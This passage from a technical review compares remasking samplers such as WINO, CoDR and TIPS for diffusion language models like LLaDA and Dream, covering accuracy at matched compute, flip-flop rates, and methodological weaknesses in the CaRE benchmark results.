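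A separate group found the same pattern, which is useful because Jazbec is also a lead author of the paper by Frković and colleagues. In *TIPS*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested many samplers on LLaDA with the 1,819 test problems of GSM8K and MATH-500. With up to 256 passes and the whole answer as one block, threshold decoding solved 33.5%, random positions 42.6% and WINO 49.4%. WINO's 16-point lead over threshold decoding disappeared with smaller blocks, where WINO reached 65.2% with blocks of 128 and threshold decoding reached 67.0% with blocks of 32.

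### Exact checks do no better

Frković and colleagues tested whether the leak through neighbouring tokens limits WINO by replacing its shadow output with the exact leave-one-out probability. On HumanEval with LLaDA, this version used about 14 times as many passes and was no more accurate. The shadow output and the exact probability agreed on the most likely token more than 96% of the time, so the leak matters little in practice. When the sampler instead used the network's ordinary output at visible positions, remasking did not improve on threshold decoding.

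Other changes to WINO didn't help either. Frković and colleagues tried different verification thresholds, a limit of one remasking per position, and a shadow block whose masks can't attend to each other. They also tried remasking a token only when the shadow block gives a different token a higher probability. All versions performed about the same.

### Most remasked tokens come back

With LLaDA, about 75% to 90% of WINO's remaskings were flip-flops, depending on the benchmark and threshold. With Dream, about 80% to 95% were. The rate was almost the same in right and wrong answers, so frequent flip-flops aren't a sign that an answer is wrong. On GSM8K with LLaDA, for example, the rate was 74.6% in right answers and 77.9% in wrong ones.

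Xiang and colleagues reported similar rates for WINO, at 89% with LLaDA and 97% with Dream. COVER's rates were much lower, at 22% and 24%, partly because its direct overwrites always count as changes and the tokens its check confirms don't count as revisions.

Frković and colleagues tested two explanations for the flip-flops. The first explanation is that the sampler wrote later tokens to fit the doubtful one, so those tokens lead the network back to it. To test this, they also remasked each doubtful token's neighbours, defined as either the one or two positions on each side or the tokens written in the same step or the next. Accuracy stayed the same or fell, and flip-flops often became more frequent. The second explanation is that always taking the most probable token brings back the old choice. Drawing the replacement at random lowered the flip-flop rate only slightly and didn't improve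 accuracy.

They conclude that the network itself is the bottleneck. WINO finds the same doubtful positions as an exact check, but the network rarely predicts a different token there. This explanation fits the results well, although the neighbour test can't rule out the influence of more distant text. A wrong number early in a calculation can affect every later line, and hiding two tokens on either side of a position would leave most of those lines visible.

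If the network is the bottleneck, revision should work better when the network is trained to revise. Zheng and colleagues trained PURL to overwrite its own errors, and editing improves its accuracy without any extra passes. A version trained without planted errors never changed a token, no matter how many tokens it wrote per step.

Even models trained to overwrite change few tokens. Mann and colleagues compared the first token accepted at each position with the final one in HumanEval+ programs. Under ordinary decoding, the two differed at 0.27% of positions with DiffusionGemma and 2.80% with LLaDA2.1-mini. The shares rose to 1.98% and 4.29% when the models wrote tokens before the previous block was final, and so relied on text that could still change. These are shares of all tokens, so they are not comparable with flip-flop rates, which are shares of revised tokens.

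### Larger gains with random sampling

WINO helps more when the sampler draws tokens at random. Frković and colleagues tested this with LLaDA in blocks of 32, generating 64 answers to each problem. They report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. The table gives WINO's average gain over threshold decoding in points, at two temperatures:

| Temperature | One answer (pass@1) | 64 answers (pass@64) |
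|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| 1.5 | +1.6 | +0.3 |

Random draws give revision more errors to correct. But both samplers used a writing threshold of 0.6, which doesn't guarantee the same number of passes. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra compute, a problem the main comparison avoids.

Frković and colleagues attribute the smaller gain at 64 answers to a loss of variety. If the answers resemble each other, the later ones add little. The smaller gain alone is weak evidence for this, because the gain can shrink even when WINO's answers are just as varied. For example, if WINO raises the chance of solving a problem from 50% to 55%, both samplers will almost certainly solve it at least once in 64 attempts.

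The entropy measurements are more direct. On MATH-500, WINO remasked 3.6% of positions. At those positions, the average entropy of the network's predictions fell from 1.15 when the sampler first wrote a token to 0.43 when it wrote the final one. WINO thus removes choices at the points where answers were most likely to diverge. Because so few positions are involved, average entropy over the whole text was only slightly lower with WINO (0.61) than with threshold decoding (0.64).

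Randomness can also come from the choice of positions. dUltra (2025) trains LLaDA together with an added module that predicts the probability of writing each masked position in the current step. The sampler makes a separate random draw for each position, so it sometimes writes tokens that threshold decoding would have left masked. dUltra reaches about 80% on GSM8K in about 20 passes, while threshold decoding needs about 50.

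Adding WINO to dUltra raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points over the four benchmarks and took about two extra passes. That is a much larger gain for the extra compute than WINO gives with threshold decoding. The figures are averages over three runs. However, the shadow block also slows the other 20 or so passes, so the added compute is more than two passes' worth.

Learned random choices can increase variety without any revision. Jazbec and colleagues' own policy, which decides positions in a similar way but leaves the language model unchanged, led threshold decoding by 1.0 point with one answer and 2.6 points with 32. WINO's lead shrinks as the number of answers grows.

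### Two later methods with gains at matched compute

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoDR*, report a small but fairly consistent gain at block length 32, where the other methods had struggled. After each block, their sampler makes two extra passes, one with every second written token masked and one with the remaining tokens masked. It compares each token's new probability with the one recorded when the sampler wrote it, and remasks the token if its probability has fallen. Unlike WINO, CoDR also checks earlier blocks. The scores are averages over the same four benchmarks:

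| Model | Threshold decoding | With CoDR |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 47.87% in 86 passes | 48.93% in 123 passes |
| Dream | 59.09% in 91 passes | 60.20% in 135 passes |

Extra compute alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Wu and colleagues gave threshold decoding more passes by raising its threshold, but it got no better on HumanEval and GSM8K with LLaDA. Remasking a similar number of random tokens didn't help either. The 95% interval for LLaDA's average gain runs from 0.3 to 1.8 points. But Wu and colleagues compared several versions of their method on HumanEval and part of GSM8K, which also count towards the averages, so the gain may be slightly inflated. They didn't test WINO, Saber or COVER.

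Only 3% to 4% of the tokens that CoDR remasked changed, so accuracy can improve even when the flip-flop rate is high. A few useful changes can be enough. On HumanEval with LLaDA, the 1.2-point gain amounts to two more correct programs.

Zhang and colleagues' TIPS learns when to remask. After each pass, a small network with about 600,000 parameters selects which positions should be visible, and it can reveal or remask any position. Its inputs are the probability of each token and that token's lead over the best alternative. A fixed schedule sets the average share of visible tokens. The network is trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, while LLaDA stays unchanged.

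To measure what remasking contributes, Zhang and colleagues trained a second version that can only reveal tokens. They compared the two on 1,024 held-out mathematics problems, with the whole answer as one block:

| Passes | Reveal only | Reveal and remask |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| 32 | 47.8% | 56.2% |
| 64 | 51.3% | 58.2% |

Here remasking adds about 7 or 8 points at 32 and 64 passes, at equal compute and without retraining the language model. The result comes from one training run per version, in the setting where long blocks make it hard to write tokens in a good order.

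Short blocks again remove most of revision's advantage when compute is plentiful. On the 1,819 test problems, TIPS with one block scored 58.5% in 32 passes, compared with 37.9% for threshold decoding with blocks of 32. At 64 passes, threshold decoding led 65.6% to 63.1%. A version of TIPS with two blocks reached 68.2% at 256 passes, 1.2 points above threshold decoding's best score. When Zhang and colleagues ran TIPS for four passes on answers that threshold decoding had finished, it corrected five of the 1,819 and made no correct answer wrong.

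Some researchers suggest that remasking may help even when the same token returns, because other positions can change while a misleading token is hidden. Xiang and colleagues regard the temporary loss of a token as purely harmful. Both can be right, depending on whether the hidden token was correct and provided useful context or was wrong and distracting.

The TIPS paper also shows that scores depend heavily on how the compute budget is defined. With blocks of 32, threshold decoding scored 37.8% when Zhang and colleagues limited every answer to 64 passes, and 65.6% when they adjusted the threshold so that answers averaged about 64. Their main comparison used the average for threshold decoding but a hard limit for WINO, so their WINO scores are reliable only at budgets large enough that the limit no longer matters.

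### Hidden passes in tests on free text

In free text, a vague budget can hide even larger differences. *Care* (Shah, Chakraborty and Gupta, 2026) proposes a standard test of revision, called CaRE, that counts actual passes and varies the temperature. The paper applies it to simple rules, such as remasking random positions or those with the highest entropy, but not to WINO, Saber or COVER.

With the base version of LLaDA and a nominal budget of 256 steps, generating 128 tokens took 128 passes without remasking, 257 with random remasking, 437 with the high-entropy rule, and 513 with a rule based on running confidence. These differences in compute can reverse the ranking of two methods. For example, on 100 HumanEval problems at the same nominal budget, the high-entropy rule scored 31.7% and no remasking scored 28.3%. When both used 437 passes, the high-entropy rule scored 31.7% and no remasking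 scored 32.0%. All these gaps are within the margin of error for 100 problems, so the results don't settle which method is better.

The temperature setting in CaRE controls how much random noise the sampler adds when it writes tokens. These are the MAUVE scores for continuations of web pages at 256 nominal steps:

| Rule | Temperature 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remasking | 0.652 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.970 |
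| Random remasking | 0.589 | 0.800 | 0.883 | 0.980 |
| Highest entropy | 0.561 | 0.820 | 0.652 | 0.565 |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.1 improves every rule by more than 0.2, while the rules differ by less than 0.1 at temperature 0. A paper that compares two revision methods at different temperatures may therefore mostly measure the effect of temperature. Shah and colleagues conclude that temperature matters more than the choice of rule, but this doesn't hold at a temperature of 0.5, where the rules differ by about 0.4.

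The high-entropy rule loses most of the improvement that noise brings. At a temperature of 0.25, its MAUVE score is 0.652, compared with 0.948 without remasking, even though it uses over three times as many passes. The loss grows with the amount of remasking. MAUVE was 0.896 when the rule remasked 5% of positions per step, 0.602 at 15% and 0.482 at 30%, with a single run at each setting.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, because repeated remasking pushes each text towards the model's most typical output. The low entropy of WINO's rewritten tokens also suggests a loss of variety. Random remasking does far less harm, and at a temperature of 0.5 it scores as well as no remasking. The damage therefore seems to come from repeatedly remasking the uncertain positions, where texts differ most.

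Other measures of variety conflict. With the high-entropy rule, the number of distinct three-word sequences falls sharply, but the texts in a set also overlap least with each other, as measured by Self-BLEU. MAUVE responds to quality as well as variety, so some of its drop may reflect worse writing.

### Weak points in the CaRE results

Many of CaRE's scores, including the whole random-remasking row above, come from a single run, and single runs are unreliable here. Three runs of the high-entropy rule, all with 128 steps and a temperature of 0.25, scored 0.709, 0.821 and 0.878.

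A more basic problem with the comparison at matched compute is that Shah and colleagues don't explain what the sampler without remasking does with extra passes. They state that it needs exactly 128 passes for 128 tokens, whatever the nominal budget, but their table also lists it at 256 and 512 passes, with MAUVE rising from 0.601 to 0.645 and 0.671. At temperature 0, this sampler has no way to improve its output once it has written every token. It is also unclear what the extra passes do in the HumanEval result for no remasking at 437 passes. The table also describes its scores for no remasking as averages of three runs, but 0.601 and 0.645 are identical to the first run's results listed elsewhere in the paper, where the averages are 0.632 and 0.652.

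The statistical analysis has problems too. It covers two rules, four temperatures and three budgets, with three runs of each combination, but the paper lists all three runs for only 8 of the 24 combinations. The paper reports the rule's effect as 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the other statistics in the same table imply 0.57. Correcting the figure would strengthen the case that temperature, with an effect of 0.91, matters more than the rule, but the discrepancy makes the analysis harder to trust.

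The perplexity results are another reason for caution. With 64-token prompts and 128 steps, perplexity was 7.6 without remasking and 16.2 with the high-entropy rule. With 32-token prompts, the order reversed, with a perplexity of 7.3 without remasking and 6.6 with the rule. Shah and colleagues still describe the ranking of the rules as consistent between the two set-ups.

The main result, 0.948 against 0.652, is better supported. Both scores are averages of three runs, and the unexplained passes can't account for the gap, because the higher-scoring sampler should need less compute. The high-entropy rule or its nearest equivalent also scored lower with all twelve models tested, although the gap was only 0.034 for Dream's base model.

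### Why ReMDM gained so much more

Extra compute doesn't fully explain ReMDM's large gains on web text, because it was already far ahead of the plain sampler when both used 1,024 passes. But those tests differ from Frković and colleagues' main comparison in almost every other respect:

| | ReMDM on web text | Frković and colleagues' main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 169 million parameters | 7 to 8 billion parameters |
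| Output | 1,024 tokens of free text | 256-token answers to set problems |
| Choice of position | random | most confident first |
| Choice of token | random draw among likely tokens | most probable token |
| Sampler without revision | MAUVE of 0.042 at 1,024 passes | threshold decoding |

The plain sampler in the ReMDM tests draws tokens from a weak model at random positions and can never remove a bad one, so its texts contain many errors that a second draw would probably fix. Threshold decoding avoids many such errors by writing only tokens that the network predicts with high confidence, and the remaining errors are often ones the network would repeat. The baseline in CaRE is also much stronger: LLaDA without remasking already scores about 0.95 with a little noise, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

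ReMDM's gains also shrink on large models. Wu and colleagues tested it in blocks of 32 on their four benchmarks. With 512 passes, it scored 48.4% with LLaDA and 60.3% with Dream. Writing one token per step took 256 passes and scored 47.8% and 59.8%, so ReMDM used twice the compute to gain about half a point.

These experiments differed in model size, task and sampling rule all at once, so we can't tell from them which factor matters most. The tests with LLaDA suggest that sampling plays a large part, since WINO improved the same model more when tokens or positions were chosen at random.
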